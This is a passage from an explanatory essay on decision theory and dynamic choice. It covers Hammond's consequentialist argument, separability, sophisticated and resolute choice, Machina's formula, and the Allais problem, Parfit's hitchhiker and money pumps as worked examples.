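People with the usual preferences abandon their plan in exactly one of the two versions. If they would take the 2,400 after drawing a marked ticket, they keep to their plan when the other tickets pay 2,400 but not when the other tickets pay nothing, because in that version they had planned to gamble. If they would gamble after the draw, they abandon their plan when the other tickets pay 2,400 instead. Either way, they drop a plan without learning anything they hadn't allowed for when they made it.

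The failure can cost money. Suppose a sophisticated chooser foresees that they will take the 2,400 in the version where the other tickets pay nothing, and gives a friend 10 before the draw to lock in the gamble. Whatever ticket comes up, this person is 10 poorer than someone who takes the gamble when the time comes.

Savage's example of the car radio is a fairly good analogy. Like the price of the car, the payment on the other 66 tickets is common to both options and seems to change how people see the rest. But the buyer pays for the car whichever option he picks, whereas the other 66 tickets matter only if one of them is drawn. A critic can say that certainty is a property of the whole gamble in the first row, and that we miss it if we look only at the 34 marked tickets.

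### Avoiding regret, and trees that grow

In 2022 Hammond gave the argument a new foundation, which he regards as an advance on the 1988 paper. He no longer begins with conditions on behaviour. He begins with preferences between pairs of gambles, which determine which member of a pair, if either, the agent would regret choosing. He calls the preferences "prerational" if some behaviour rule can be explained, in every finite tree, as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. Formally, the rule must satisfy

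Φ(T≥n) = F(T≥n) \ R(F(T≥n))

at every node n, where R(F) contains the regrettable members of F and the backslash removes them. Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive, satisfy the independence axiom, and satisfy a strong form of the sure-thing principle. The last of these is a counterpart of the independence axiom for events without known probabilities, such as the result of a horse race.

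Hammond uses "regrettable" only for results of mistakes that the agent could have recognised beforehand. A person who sensibly turns down a bad bet and then sees it win has nothing to regret in this sense. Hammond also excludes the feeling of regret, which other theorists count as part of an outcome. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a different test, on which behaviour is irrational for a person who would want to change it after seeing it analysed. Someone who studies the Allais problem and is still content with the usual preferences passes Gilboa's test but fails Hammond's.

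Prerationality probably should not persuade anyone who rejected the 1988 argument. Its definition already assumes separability, because the formula applies the same R to a subtree whatever larger tree it belongs to. Hammond accepts that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent over time, but he considers this irrelevant because the agent need not follow an earlier plan when making the later move.

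The 2026 paper, which contains the story of Odysseus and Circe's advice, drops the assumption that the tree describes the whole problem. Hammond's example is an agency considering whether to deepen a village well. A first cost-benefit analysis may reveal that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages, and the agency then has to make a new choice about whether to pay for a groundwater survey. Chess players similarly can't follow every line of play to the end. Hammond cuts the tree off where analysis has to stop and assigns a subjective numerical evaluation to whatever might follow. The agent makes the best first move in this truncated tree, enriches the subtree that remains, and repeats the process. Hammond argues that a form of expected utility theory still applies when these evaluations replace consequences.

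This is a good reason to keep plans open to revision when the tree has grown. A defender of plans can accept that, but in the Allais problem the tree hasn't grown, because the person always knew that a marked ticket might come up.

Subjective evaluations also bring the agent's dispositions back into the model. A chess player who tends to blunder in endgames should value a position that leads to an endgame less than a stronger player would. The two players may therefore need different values at the same cut-off point.

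### When choosing at each node agrees with choosing a policy

For the grower, backward induction and the table of policies gave the same answer. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, work out in general when the two methods agree. They assume only that, given any set of gambles and any information about what has happened so far, the agent can pick out at least one gamble as acceptable. The agent needn't have probabilities or payoffs.

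There are two ways to find the acceptable policies for a subtree. One is to find them for the full tree and then keep only the part of each that concerns the subtree. The other is to consider the subtree alone. If the two methods always give the same result for subtrees that an acceptable policy might reach, the agent's way of choosing is "subtree perfect". Huntley and Troffaes prove that this is so exactly when three properties hold:

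- If two gambles are identical given what has already happened, the agent accepts both or neither.
- The agent's choices follow a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every option pays the same when some event fails to occur, the agent accepts the same options as it would on learning that the event had occurred.

The first property is close to a technicality. The third is related to the independence axiom, and the usual Allais preferences violate it. When all three hold, some way of choosing node by node allows exactly the same policies.

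The second property can fail for an agent with reasonable attitudes. Suppose the grower has no idea how likely rain is, and rejects an option only if another would do better whether or not it rains. In the morning a cooperative offers her 50 for the crop if the week is dry and 30 if it is wet. If she declines, she must sign with one of two other buyers in the evening.

| Contract | Dry week | Wet week |
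|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (morning only) | 50 | 30 |
| Juice maker | 40 | 20 |
| Winemaker | 100 | 10 |

In the morning she chooses among whole policies and rejects the juice maker, because the cooperative pays more in either weather. She can't rank the cooperative against the winemaker, so both remain acceptable. By evening the cooperative's offer is no longer available. If she looks only at the subtree, she can't rank the juice maker against the winemaker, so the juice maker's contract is acceptable again. She may then accept it and get less than the cooperative would have paid her, whatever the weather. To avoid this, she has to remember an option she can no longer take.

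Backward induction still works for her in Huntley and Troffaes's general form. She carries both evening contracts back to the morning, compares all three, and eliminates the juice maker. Backward induction can therefore identify the right policies for an agent who would go wrong by choosing from the subtree alone. Huntley and Troffaes find subtree perfectness desirable and advise caution before giving it up. They also point out that a person who selects a whole policy in advance has only their own resolve to make them follow it.

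The grower's contracts are relevant to a recent exchange about completeness, the claim that a rational agent can compare any two options. In the comments on Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni suggests that Hammond's theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour can be represented as if its preferences were complete. Grilo agrees, since a person who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily acts just like a person who finds them equally good. That is right for a single pair, but with three options the two people can behave differently. If the grower found the winemaker as good as each of the other two buyers, she would have to find those two equally good, yet she prefers the cooperative to the juice maker. No complete and transitive ranking represents her choices, so Hammond's conditions exclude her.

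The philosopher Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle is a more modest requirement that applies only to trees in which the agent has one choice to make. In such a tree, an agent may choose an option on reaching the node if and only if the agent may choose, in advance, the plan of taking that option there. The principle applies to the sequential Allais problem, which has a single choice node. It rules out planning to gamble and then taking the 2,400, but it allows a person to take the 2,400 in one version and gamble in the other if they planned to do so. Deriving the independence axiom requires the further assumption that the choice after the draw depends only on the subtree.

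In *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Sarin and Wakker derive the independence axiom from much less than Hammond assumes. Folding back is backward induction in which the decision-maker replaces each later gamble with the sum of money she considers equally good. In their example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the weather first and then the crowd, draw the crowd first and then the weather, or use a single node with all four combinations. All three trees seem to represent the same problem, so the vendor should evaluate them alike.

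If she folds back the tree with the weather first, her ranking of the possible profits on a warm day can't depend on what she would earn on a cold one. If she folds it back with the crowd first, her ranking of the profits from a big crowd can't depend on what she would earn from a small one. By a theorem of the economist W. M. Gorman, these two conditions together imply that the profit in each of the four cases contributes separately to the total value, which gives the independence axiom. Many rivals to expected utility theory allow folding back in one order, so one order alone would not give the axiom.

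### Payoffs when other people are involved

When a decision problem involves other people, separability rules out some familiar attitudes. *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, by Andrés Perea, describes a person about to walk out of an argument with his friend Barbara. He wants to slam the door if he thinks she would have shouted at him had he stayed, and to leave quietly if he thinks she would not have. What she would have done lies outside the subtree that begins when he leaves, so separability excludes this preference unless the modeller includes her hypothetical shouting in the outcome.

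Perea also separates two meanings of "consequentialism". In the preference-based version, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on how likely each is to bring about each consequence, given the player's beliefs about the other players. The utility-based version requires a single payoff for each consequence, such that the player always ranks strategies by their expected payoff. Putting payoffs at end points requires this stronger version.

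A player can satisfy the preference-based version even when no payoffs could produce the player's preferences. This happens in a game with three players who don't see all of each other's moves. The first player is indifferent between end points 7 and 2 and between 2 and 8, but prefers 7 to 1 and 1 to 8. Payoffs would have to make 7 and 8 equal and also make 7 greater than 8, which is impossible. The preference-based version still holds because each preference shows up only against a particular combination of moves by the other two players. For any two different strategies in this game, the player's beliefs about the others can be worked out exactly from the probabilities of the end points. Different beliefs therefore never yield the same pair of gambles, so the preference-based condition rules nothing out.

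Perea proves that the two versions agree if the player has only two strategies, if everyone sees all past choices, or if there are only two players and neither forgets anything. The proof assumes that the player's preferences have an expected utility representation and that no strategy weakly dominates another (is never worse and sometimes better). A single agent facing chance looks much like the two-player case, so the choice between the versions probably matters little in ordinary decision trees.

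### Which condition a critic would deny

Sarin and Wakker's result weakens objections to Hammond's first condition. "Every finite tree" includes many trees that nobody will ever face, but the vendor needs only four combinations of weather and crowd. That leaves the second and third conditions open to challenge. The table below shows what different people do in the Allais problem when the other 66 tickets pay nothing. It assumes that a person with the usual preferences would take the 2,400 if offered only the choice in the subtree.

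| Person | Choosing before the draw | Choosing after drawing a marked ticket | Condition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | Option with the higher expected payoff | The same option | None |
| Usual preferences, sophisticated | Gamble | 2,400 | Third (consequentialism) |
| Usual preferences, resolute | Gamble | Gamble | Second (separability) |

The sophisticated chooser looks only at the subtree, but gets a different result depending on whether the choice comes before or after the draw. The economist Uzi Segal defended a position of this kind, folding back trees without assuming that a two-stage gamble is as good as a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. Sarin and Wakker reply that he has to give up something more basic, the freedom to put the weather and the crowd in either order in the tree. They allow that the order of events could influence people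 in a psychology experiment, but they think that for an analyst advising someone on a decision, it is an arbitrary feature of how the tree is drawn.

The resolute chooser gets the same result in trees of either shape and never needs to pay a friend to lock in the gamble. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina both adopt this approach. One drawback is that ordinary folding back no longer works, because the value of one node depends on what would have happened at another.

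Separability is thus the condition that most needs a defence, and the theorem can't provide one because it assumes separability. In the normal-form paper, Hammond writes that his arguments "do not really justify" expected utility theory, but show that its critics should explain how to make decisions in trees. The independent support for separability is still the idea that a choice can't change what has already happened.

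### Problems with predictors

All of these theorems assume that the chance probabilities don't depend on the agent's policy. Huntley and Troffaes explicitly state a version of this assumption, which they call "act-state independence", and don't address cases where it fails.

Newcomb's problem with an opaque box can still be drawn as one of Hammond's trees. These trees give every choice node its own information state, so the modeller has to draw the agent's choice first and the opening of box B after it, as a chance node whose probabilities may depend on the path. An evidential decision theorist will write a 99% chance of the million after "take only box B" and 1% after "take both". A causal decision theorist will write the same probability after either choice. The theorem applies to both trees, but doesn't help the modeller choose between them.

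The hitchhiker's problem doesn't allow this, because he learns whether the driver stopped before he decides whether to pay. Suppose we apply Hammond's conditions anyway, with the driver who reads dispositions correctly 90% of the time. A policy of paying then gives the hitchhiker a 90% chance of 9, and a policy of not paying gives him a 10% chance of 10. In a tree where he chooses directly between those gambles, he would surely take the first. By the third condition, he must obtain the same gamble in the original problem, which means paying in town. But his subtree in town contains only the payoffs 9 and 10, and by separability he must take the 10. No behaviour rule can satisfy both conditions here if it selects the better chance of rescue in the choice between gambles and the larger payoff in the town subtree.

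A causal decision theorist will say that this misdescribes the traveller's options. The driver has already acted by the time he chooses. Whatever the probability *q* that she stopped, he can have a chance *q* of 9 or, by refusing, a chance *q* of 10. Refusing is then better, and the two conditions agree again. On this view, the dispute is about which gambles belong in F(T), and Hammond's theorem takes F(T) as given.

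Hammond ran into a related difficulty when he extended his approach to games. He discovers an agent's preferences by varying its options and seeing what it chooses. In a decision tree, varying the options doesn't affect chance events such as the weather. In a game, as the economists Marco Mariotti and Pierpaolo Battigalli pointed out, the other players may expect different behaviour from someone with different options and change their own strategies. Hammond adopts Battigalli's solution of adding an exact copy of the player, which bets on what the others will do but can't affect their results. Hammond can then vary the copy's options while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. He infers that the original player should act as the copy would in an equivalent problem. For a traveller whose driver responds to the traveller's disposition, that inference assumes the point in dispute, because the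 copy's choice doesn't affect whether anyone stops.

Perfect predictors raise a further problem, because a refuser then never reaches town and Hammond's first condition excludes chance branches with probability zero. Hammond excludes them with good reason. If α could be zero in the independence formula, the left side would reduce to a comparison of ν with itself, which always holds, so every gamble would be at least as good as every other. In his work on extended probabilities, Hammond replaces the zeros with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. He needs them for games, where testing a proposed equilibrium means asking how players would respond to a move that nobody makes in that equilibrium. An infinitesimal chance of reaching town would give the refuser's choice there some weight, but it would still be a fixed number on a branch, the same for travellers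 who pay and travellers who refuse.

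## Writing commitments into the outcomes or adding earlier moves

Someone who accepts separability can still think that the traveller should pay the driver. On this view, decision trees are a sound format, but the modeller drew this one badly. If the tree described the end points more fully, or included an extra move at the beginning, ordinary backward induction would yield the result that the traveller should pay.

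### The cost of breaking faith

In AlephNeil's version, the traveller in town gets 9 if he pays and 10 if he refuses. Suppose he hates breaking his word to someone who rescued him, and that doing so costs him *c*. Refusing now brings 10 − *c*, so paying is best when

9 > 10 − *c*, that is, when *c* > 1.

With *c* = 3, the traveller gets 9 if he pays in town and 7 if he doesn't. Backward induction has him pay, so a driver who reads dispositions can see that he will, and he gets his lift nine times in ten. This preserves separability but changes the payoffs so that paying is no longer worse for him. The model therefore no longer represents Parfit's case, in which the traveller knows that paying would be worse.

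If he made the same promise to the driver who stops for anybody, he would pay her too, because refusing is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and paying is worth 8.1. The penalty for breaking a promise therefore removes the contrast between the two drivers without explaining it. To restore the contrast, a modeller has to make the penalty depend on why the driver stopped, perhaps by making it worse to cheat a driver who trusted him than one who would have picked up a known crook. That is a further claim about what the traveller values, though many people might feel the same way.

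The format allows a payoff, like a chance probability, to depend on the path that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice gives an example from the philosopher John Broome. Abraham can save Isaac by never setting out for the mountain or by turning back at its foot. Broome counts turning back as the worse outcome because by then Abraham has damaged the trust between them.

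A traveller who would keep his word whatever the consequences is harder to model, because no finite *c* is large enough. If keeping promises takes priority over everything else, an act with any chance of leading to a broken promise is worse than every act with none, so he could hardly promise anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory raises the same difficulty for an absolute ban on killing innocent people.

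### Regret and the Allais tickets

Broome and others have used redescription to defend the usual preferences in the Allais problem. Suppose a person values money at face value. When the other 66 tickets pay nothing, the gamble has an expected payoff of 825 and the sure option 816, so it makes sense to gamble. When the other tickets pay 2,400, the gamble still has the higher expected payoff, 2,409 against 2,400, yet many people refuse it. The redescription distinguishes plain "nothing" from "nothing, after turning down a certain 2,400", and gives the second outcome a payoff of −*r* for the regret. The gamble is then worth 2,409 − 0.01*r*. If *r* exceeds 900, this is less than 2,400, and both of the usual preferences maximise expected payoff.

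The inconsistency over time also disappears. After the person draws a marked ticket, the 2,400 is certain in both versions, so they could regret gambling in either one. With *r* = 1,000, the gamble is then worth about 2,397, and the person takes the 2,400. They would also have planned to take it, because planning to gamble after the draw has an expected payoff of 815 once the regret is included. They might still pay a friend up to 9 to lock in the gamble before the draw, but the payment now buys protection from regret, because they would never have a certain 2,400 to turn down.

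To account for the Allais preferences, this regret has to include an extra penalty for losing something that was certain. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define the regret of an act in a given state as the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available from any act on the menu in that state. The one losing ticket leaves the gambler 2,400 short in both versions of the Allais problem, so regret in this sense doesn't separate them. Halpern and Leung also note that, for an agent with a single set of probabilities, minimising expected regret ranks acts in the same order as maximising expected payoff.

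Their definition also shows how regret can depend on options outside the subtree. The winemaker's contract pays the grower 10 in a wet week. Her regret is 20 if the menu includes the cooperative's offer of 30, but 10 if the only alternative is the juice maker's offer of 20. The cooperative's offer has lapsed by evening, and whether it should still count is the old question about separability. A modeller who writes a number at the end point assumes an answer to that question without defending it.

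Redescription also fits badly with Hammond's first condition, which covers trees of every shape. "Nothing, after turning down a guaranteed 2,400" makes no sense as a prize in a tree where nobody was offered 2,400. The decision theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory avoids such combinations because it ranks only what the agent considers possible. The entry also describes Lara Buchak's alternative, which does not redescribe the outcomes. In her theory, winning nothing is equally bad in every gamble, but how much it lowers a gamble's value depends partly on what else the gamble might have paid.

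### Symbolic utility

Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, proposes another kind of value that an ordinary tree leaves out, which he calls symbolic utility. Suppose someone with a principle against eating dessert is tempted by a slice of cake. Eating it may make later lapses more likely, and may be evidence that they will happen. Nozick thinks that eating it can also stand for all the other lapses, and that some of their disutility then attaches to this slice. Similarly, paying the driver might stand for being someone who keeps their word, and so might be worth more than 1 to the traveller.

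Nozick argues that symbolic utility can't simply be added to the payoffs, because it doesn't follow the formula for expected payoff. Half a chance of reaching a goal need not have half the goal's symbolic utility, and may have none. For example, a traveller who promised to pay his driver but gives him only a one-in-ten chance of being paid hasn't kept a tenth of his promise. Nozick also suggests that certainty has a symbolic utility of its own, which could explain the Allais preferences. On this view, raising a chance from 0.9 to 1 matters more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, but the difference disappears when both changes are parts of a larger gamble.

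Nozick therefore wants decision theory to treat symbolic utility separately, but admits that a detailed account of it does not yet exist. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) examines where it fits in the foundations of expected utility theory. The philosopher Frank Ramsey based his measurements on "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth does not in itself matter to the agent. The article compares symbolic utility with the non-neutral propositions that Ramsey also had to recognise.

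### Which differences may count

If one modeller can subtract 3 from the traveller's payoff for breaking his word, another can subtract 3 for refusing to pay the driver of a red car, unless something restricts which penalties are allowed. With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any pattern of choice maximises expected payoff, so the theory no longer rules anything out.

Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice says that staying home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, so it is a different outcome from staying home when he could have visited Rome. He now has four outcomes, which he can rank consistently from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering. But anyone with circular preferences could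 make them consistent by dividing outcomes in this way.

Broome replies that two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule counts a broken promise as a real difference, but not the colour of a car. It is less clear whether Maurice's fear of looking cowardly qualifies. Under the rule, decision theory can no longer leave people free to want whatever they like so long as they are consistent. Broome accepts this, and uses it to argue against the followers of Hume who think consistency is all that rationality requires. The philosopher James Dreier prefers a looser test, under which Maurice only has to really care about the difference. But a traveller with a sincere feeling about red cars would presumably pass that test.

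Another response is to accept that expected utility theory rules nothing out and use it as a framework for describing what people believe and want. The decision theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this response with Francesco Guala. It may suit a social scientist, but it won't help a traveller decide whether to pay.

Broome's rule is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't settle the dispute about plans. Suppose a modeller assigns a lower payoff to outcomes in which the agent departs from their own plan. Hammond and McClennen will disagree about whether that departure is a difference that justifies a preference, so the modeller can't use the new payoff as evidence for either view.

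Another problem remains whatever rule the modeller uses for outcomes. Suppose the outcomes include every justified cost, but the traveller minds breaking his word only a little, with *c* = 0.4. In town he gets 9 for paying and 9.6 for refusing. By backward induction, he will refuse, so the perceptive driver usually leaves him in the desert, as in Parfit's original case. A commitment is supposed to make him pay even when the payoffs favour refusing after every cost has been counted, but redescribing the outcomes can only represent a traveller whose payoffs favour paying.

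### Starting the tree earlier

Instead of changing the outcomes, a modeller can add a move at the start, where the traveller chooses before his journey whether to become trustworthy or stay as he is. It seems legitimate to assign a 0.9 chance that the driver stops if the traveller becomes trustworthy and a 0.1 chance if he stays as he is, because both probabilities depend only on an earlier move. The result depends on how the modeller treats the later choice in town.

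| After he "becomes trustworthy" | Value of becoming trustworthy | Value of staying as he is |
|---|---|---|
| He can still refuse, and the driver stops with probability 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| He can still refuse, and the driver foresees that he will | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| He can only pay | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |

If the choice in town remains, he still gets 9 for paying and 10 for refusing, so by backward induction he refuses. The move called "becoming trustworthy" in the first row therefore only fools the driver. Correcting the probability, as in the second row, makes the move worthless. In the third row, the move is worth 7.1 more than staying as he is, but only because the modeller has deleted the option of refusing. A contract with a penalty of more than 1 for refusing would work equally well, by changing a payoff in town. Deleting the option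 and adding the penalty are both precommitments. None of the rows describes a man who pays because he has committed himself, even though he could refuse and would gain by it.

Most people who keep their promises could break them. Some thoroughly honest people may be unable to refuse, and one could defend the third row on that basis, but then the question of what such a person should do in town doesn't arise.

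A person can precommit without a physical restraint or a contract. Nozick describes someone who wants to go to more plays but knows that, when the evening comes, staying home will seem more attractive. This person buys tickets in advance, even though the box office will still have some on the night. The theatregoer hates to waste a ticket, so having one makes an evening at home less appealing. Economists call this habit irrational because the money is gone either way, but Nozick concludes that it can be a useful defence against temptation. In a note, he credits Susan Hurley with the awkward question of whether people can expect to honour costs that they incurred only to make themselves honour them later.

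The toxin puzzle has a similar circularity. Adding an earlier node can't remove it, because the billionaire's contract forbids the woman from arranging anything that would make drinking the better choice in the afternoon.

Redescribing the outcomes might still help the agent in Kavka's toxin puzzle. If she already hates abandoning a resolution more than she hates a day of illness, she can intend to drink the toxin without arranging anything beforehand, because drinking really will be better for her. But then she has a reason to drink, and the puzzle is about a person who has none.

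### Ranking whole trees

Some economists study preferences over menus, the sets of options from which a person will choose later. A dieter who prefers a restaurant that serves no cake probably expects to be tempted. The hitchhiker also prefers a smaller menu, since facing the perceptive driver is worth 8.1 to him without the option of refusing and 1.0 with it.

*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) extends this approach from menus to trees. Nobody can directly observe a sophisticated chooser's predictions, and economists have often modeled the chooser as a series of selves playing a game against one another. The paper instead uses one person's initial ranking of whole trees to show how to tell whether that person is sophisticated.

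In the main example, an urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is green, the player gets 1 whatever she has done. She can take a safe option that pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue, or she can wait to hear whether the ball is green and, if it isn't, bet on amber or blue for a prize of 1. She is cautious and values each option by its lowest expected payoff across all possible mixtures.

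At the outset, she would like to bet on blue. Since green pays anyway, this plan wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture. The plan of betting on amber might win with only 30, because there may be no green balls. Once she hears that the ball isn't green, she prefers amber, which now has a chance of at least 1/3, while the chance of blue could be zero. A sophisticated player ranks the trees as follows:

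| Tree | Value at the outset |
|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on blue (no other choice) | 2/3 |
| Take the safe option | 1/2 |
| Wait, then bet on amber (no other choice) | 1/3 |
| Wait, then bet on either colour | 1/3 |

She would like to bind herself to blue, but being free to choose blue adds nothing to the value of the last tree, so she must expect to choose amber. Given a choice between the safe option and waiting to choose a colour freely, she takes the safe option.

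The general condition is that deleting options the agent would reject at a later node leaves her just as satisfied with the tree. Siniscalchi adds two more conditions, that she can settle a later tie in advance and that an unattractive option at the first node makes the tree neither better nor worse for her. If she has a complete and transitive ranking of plans at each node, the conditions hold exactly when she is indifferent between each tree and the plan that a sophisticated chooser would carry out in it. The proof doesn't assume the independence axiom.

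An observer can learn what an agent expects to choose at a later node without asking about her later preferences separately. The observer adds a fixed prize to that node and repeats the comparison with prizes of different sizes. If the agent is indifferent between having the prize alongside the original options and having the prize alone, she expects to choose the prize.

The approach also helps explain why a sophisticated chooser might turn down free information. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, a cautious person can see a signal before betting. If the prize is 100 and the signal is wrong one time in five, the signal is worth 70 to someone who can fix her response to it in advance, but only 10 to someone who can't. In other cases, a person might pay to avoid the information because it would lead her to make choices she now wants to prevent.

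Siniscalchi assumes separability from the start, which excludes resolute choice. A resolute player would plan to bet on blue and then do it, so she would value the last tree at 2/3. A naive player would also value it at 2/3, because she wrongly expects to bet on blue. Their initial rankings are identical, and they differ only in what they do after hearing that the ball isn't green. Siniscalchi's method would attribute to both of them a later preference for blue. Siniscalchi grants that inferring later preferences from earlier ones takes a substantive assumption. That assumption fails for the resolute player, who prefers amber when the time comes but bets on blue because she planned to.

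## Resolute choice: letting an adopted plan settle later choices

The resolute player in Siniscalchi's urn example bets on blue because she planned to, though she would bet on amber if someone offered her the two bets afresh. McClennen argues that choosing this way can be rational. He begins with four conditions on choice in decision trees that each look reasonable, but a person with the usual Allais preferences can't satisfy all four.

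### Four conditions

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, states the conditions formally. In simplified notation, they involve three sets of continuations at a later node n:

- Planned(n) contains what remains, from n onward, of the plans that the agent found acceptable at the start.
- Actual(n) contains the continuations that the agent finds acceptable on reaching n.
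- Fresh(n) contains the continuations that the agent would find acceptable if the subtree at n were a new problem with no past.

McClennen's conditions are then as follows:

1. Simple reduction: if the agent's only choice comes at the start, a plan is acceptable exactly when the gamble it leads to is acceptable in a direct choice among gambles.
2. Equivalence of table and tree: a plan is acceptable in the tree exactly when it is acceptable in a table from which the agent picks a whole plan in one move.
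3. Separability: Actual(n) = Fresh(n).
4. Dynamic consistency: Actual(n) = Planned(n), provided that some initially acceptable plan leads to n.

In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book, McClennen finds that the principle Hammond calls consequentialism contains the first two conditions. Machina, however, uses "consequentialism" to mean separability.

The conflict arises, for example, for a person who values a gamble at nine-tenths of its average payoff plus one-tenth of its worst possible payoff, and who therefore has the usual Allais preferences. In the version where the 66 unmarked tickets pay nothing, planning to gamble is worth 0.9 × 825 = 742.5 to her before the draw, and planning to take the 2,400 is worth 0.9 × 816 = 734.4. Once she holds a marked ticket, the 2,400 is worth its full amount, and the gamble, considered alone, is worth about 2,184.

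Simple reduction and the equivalence of table and tree therefore imply that the gamble is in Planned(n), while simple reduction and separability imply that the 2,400 is in Actual(n). The two sets differ, which violates dynamic consistency's requirement that they match.

McClennen adds an earlier choice to show how different people respond. Before the draw, the agent can swap her ticket for one that pays 2,401 if it is marked and 1 if it isn't. The swap is worth 735.4 to her.

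| Chooser | Before the draw | With a marked ticket | Value at the outset of what she actually does | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps her ticket, planning to gamble | Takes the 2,400 | 734.4 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Swaps | No choice left | 735.4 | Equivalence of table and tree |
| Resolute | Keeps her ticket, planning to gamble | Gambles | 742.5 | Separability |

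The naive chooser ends up 1 poorer than if she had swapped, whichever ticket she draws. The sophisticated and resolute choosers both satisfy dynamic consistency, which requires plans and later choices to agree but doesn't specify which should change when they conflict. The sophisticated chooser changes her plan to fit her later choice, while the resolute chooser changes her later choice to fit her plan.

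### What the later choice depends on

Hammond's behaviour rule takes only a subtree as input. A rule for resolute choosers also needs the adopted plan π, so it has the form c(T≥n, π), where T≥n is the subtree at node n. Two people with the same tastes who hold marked tickets and face the same subtree can then rationally choose differently, because one planned to gamble and the other did not.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gets the same behaviour in the Allais problem without mentioning plans. Suppose an agent reaches a node with probability p and would otherwise have faced the gamble r. Machina has the agent value a continuation x by

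V(px + (1 − p)r),

where V is the measure that the agent used to rank gambles at the start, and px + (1 − p)r is the compound gamble that yields x with probability p and r otherwise. By the time the agent reaches the node, r can no longer happen. For Machina, though, the agent has borne that risk, and it is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant.

In the Allais problem, p is 0.34 and r is whatever the other tickets pay. With a marked ticket in hand, the person described above arrives at these values:

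| How she values the options | Take the 2,400 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Subtree alone | 2,400 | 2,184 |
| Machina's formula, other tickets pay 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,168 |
| Machina's formula, other tickets pay nothing | 734.4 | 742.5 |

If she follows the first row, she would take the 2,400 in both versions and so abandon her plan in one of them. If she follows either of the other two rows, she would repeat the comparison she made before the draw and do what she planned in both versions.

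If she maximised expected payoff, V(px + (1 − p)r) would equal pV(x) + (1 − p)V(r). The second term is the same for every x, so r would not affect her choice, and she would lose nothing by satisfying separability.

Machina's best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If his mother considered only the choice in front of her, she would agree, and agree again after every later toss, because she would still prefer a toss to handing over the treat. Machina's formula also counts the chance Benjamin has already had. Under this formula, giving Abigail the treat now completes an even gamble between the children, while a second toss would give Benjamin a 3/4 chance overall, so she refuses.

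Lotito treats the two theories as substantially equivalent, but they differ for a modeller. If the branch that the agent didn't reach contains further choices, r depends on what the agent would have done there. A grower using Machina's formula after a wet week would need to know whether she would have made wine or juice after a dry one. The formula needs a policy for the rest of the tree as well as the path taken. If two plans were tied at the outset, V alone can't determine which one the agent adopted.

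Resolute choice and Machina's formula also give different results for the hitchhiker. If he maximises expected payoff using the table for the driver who reads dispositions, he plans to pay, and if he is resolute he pays in town. For the driver who stops for anybody, he would have planned to refuse. His subtree in town is the same in both cases, so the difference in what he does there comes entirely from the plan he adopted. Machina's formula treats the driver's 0.9 chance of stopping as fixed. Paying is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and refusing 0.9 × 10 = 9.0, so he refuses both drivers. Taking account of the risk he has borne doesn't help if the model doesn't represent how his policy affected that risk.

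### Paying someone to hold you to a plan

McClennen's main argument against sophisticated choice is that it leads people to pay for something they could do for free. Suppose the woman in the example is sophisticated, can't swap her ticket, and can pay the friend 5 to lock in the Allais gamble. Left to herself, she would take the 2,400, so declining the offer is worth 734.4 to her. Accepting is worth 742.5 − 5 = 737.5, so she accepts, as she would for any fee below 8.1.

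Whichever ticket comes up, she is then 5 poorer than if she had gambled without the friend's help. The same plan without the friend therefore dominates the one she pays for.

*The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of McClennen's book, makes the general point that an entrepreneur will have a motive to offer such services for a modest fee, and that the sophisticated chooser will accept, although she could do better by acting as her own agent.

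In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from a tree of the same shape. He studies money pumps, which are series of offers that lead people with certain preferences to pay for what they could have kept for free. The woman starts with the gamble on a marked ticket. She can pay to lock it in, and if she doesn't, she will later trade it for the 2,400. She foresees this and pays. Gustafsson takes her loss as evidence that preferences that violate the independence axiom are irrational, while McClennen takes it as evidence against separability, which Gustafsson explicitly assumes. They agree that she shouldn't pay, but the example alone can't establish whose explanation is right.

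Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, observes that competition among people selling this service would push its price close to zero, and that a customer who noticed what was happening could stop. This is a good reason not to fear ruin, but it doesn't answer McClennen's objection that the customer pays anything at all.

### Jaffray's procedure

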